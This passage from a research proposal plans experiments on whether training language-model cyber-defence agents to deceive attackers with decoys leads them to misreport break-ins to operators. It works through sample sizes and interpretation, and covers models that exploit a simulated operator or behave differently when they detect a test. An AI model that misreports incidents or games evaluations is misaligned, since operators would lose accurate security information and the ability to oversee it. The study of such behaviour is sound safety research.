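None of these variations isolates a shared skill at manipulating beliefs. The researchers could test how well each model predicts an operator's conclusions, as suggested earlier. They could also tell a model that the operator already has an independent record of the break-in. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, it is probably acting from habit and not tracking what the owner believes. The same would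 probably be true of a model that kept denying a break-in the operator could already see.

### How many reports and how many models

Suppose the models without decoys misreport 5 percent of the time, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 8 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real one. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates:

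*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055 reports in each group.

The number of reports needed depends heavily on the starting rate, so a pilot study should measure that rate first. If it were about 55 percent, as in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, detecting a rise of 3 percentage points would take about 4,280 reports per group.

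The formula also assumes that the reports are independent, but 1,055 reports from one trained model are not, because any bad habit the model happened to learn would affect all of them. Collecting more reports from that model would measure its behavior more precisely but would reveal little about what decoy training usually does.

Statisticians describe the problem with a correlation ρ between reports from the same model. With *m* reports per model, the required number of reports grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The table gives the approximate number of separately trained models that each group would need:

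| Reports per model | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11 | 21 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 12 | 54 |

When the average misreporting rate is 5 percent, the rates of models trained in the same way typically differ from that average by about 2 percentage points if ρ = 0.01 and about 5 points if ρ = 0.05. In the last column, collecting ten times as many reports per model reduces the number of models needed by only nine.

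Nobody has measured ρ for incident reports, but training runs in this field vary a lot. When Rice and colleagues retrained one of the two defenders three times with a repaired version of its published recipe, changing only the random seed, its average score ranged from −190 to −317. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues averaged over five runs of small CAGE 4 policies, and each run took about 30 hours on a laptop processor.

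The experiment would take more computing and time with language models. Three kinds of training (decoys with authorization, decoys without it, and no decoys), each with and without an operator, make six combinations, and training 21 models for each would take 126 runs. Testing would also be slow. Castro and colleagues' simulations took an average of 4,705 seconds when language models controlled every defender, compared with 45 seconds for RL policies. Using recorded incidents would shorten testing, because a model can report on one without playing through an episode.

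A first study should therefore look for a larger effect with only two recipes. Detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent takes about 137 independent reports per group, or roughly nine models writing 100 reports each if ρ is 0.05. The study should use more than one base model, because a single model could fail to show the effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B became clearly more deceptive when 2 percent of its training data was bad, while Llama 3.1 8B needed about 30 percent.

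### What the results would mean

| Result for decoy-trained models, compared with the others | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| No more misreporting under any condition | The deception stayed tied to attackers |
| More misreporting on every subject, mainly when training didn't authorize deception | A changed self-image, which permission helps to prevent |
| More misreporting only when the request contains attack cues | A conditional change that ordinary honesty tests would miss |
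| More misreporting only when the truth could bring a costly override, after training without an operator | Policy B |
| Misreporting rises when overrides cost points, equally with and without decoys | An incentive problem that decoys don't worsen |
| The same, but the rise is larger with decoys | Practice at deceiving attackers makes the incentive more dangerous |
| More errors, as often unflattering to the agent as flattering | Decoy training made the model less competent, not less honest |

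The first result would be persuasive only if the measurement were precise. If each group made 1,055 independent reports and misreported in 5 percent of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.9 points. The experiment could then rule out a 3-point rise in misreporting, but not a 1-point rise.

The researchers should count false statements and omissions separately, because a single total could hide a shift between the two like the one He and colleagues found.

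Showing that a condition increases the effect of decoy training takes more data than showing that the effect exists. To detect an extra rise of 3 points with attack cues, each of the four combinations would need about twice as many reports. A small study could therefore show that decoy training causes misreporting without showing why.

### How realistic the test would be

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) offers guidelines that can be used to judge the simulator, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. CAGE 4 meets some of these guidelines. According to TTCP, its actions take different lengths of time, the number of machines varies between episodes, and ordinary users occasionally set off false alerts.

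Hicks and colleagues warn that defenders trained against fixed scripts tend to be brittle. For this experiment, the greater risk is that the model will learn only one habit from a fixed attacker, such as starting a decoy after every scan, and nothing about influencing beliefs. If the experiment then found no misreporting, the reason might be that the attacker was too simple. Du and Kiekintveld use one attacker that withdraws at the first suspicious sign and another that continues if the target looks valuable. A defender facing both would have to adapt its deception to each attacker.

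Hicks and colleagues also object to "magic" observations, such as a flag that tells the agent which machines the attacker controls. Such a flag would make misreporting easy to score, but real agents have to infer break-ins from ambiguous evidence. On Du and Kiekintveld's network, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks just like an attacker's. If the proposed test found an effect in CAGE 4, repeating it on a network like theirs would show whether the effect persists when the evidence is ambiguous.

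The guidelines describe the agent's environment as a network with users and attackers, but no operator who reads reports. The researchers would have to simulate an operator, whose reactions would follow rules that a model could learn to exploit. A human operator might notice an evasive answer and ask a follow-up question, or might be too tired to read the report.

Using small models would make the training affordable, but the results might not apply to larger models, which might distinguish operators from attackers more reliably or conceal their misreporting better.

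Finally, a model might recognize that it is being tested. It could then report honestly because it expects someone to check, or lie because it treats the exercise as a game in which lying is part of its role. Castro and colleagues' prompts avoid any mention of a game, a simulation or a reward, which is a good start. The researchers could also ask separate copies of each model how likely each prompt is to be a test, then compare the reports written under more and less convincing prompts. If misreporting rose as the prompts became more convincing, the rate in the simulator would probably understate the rate on a real network.
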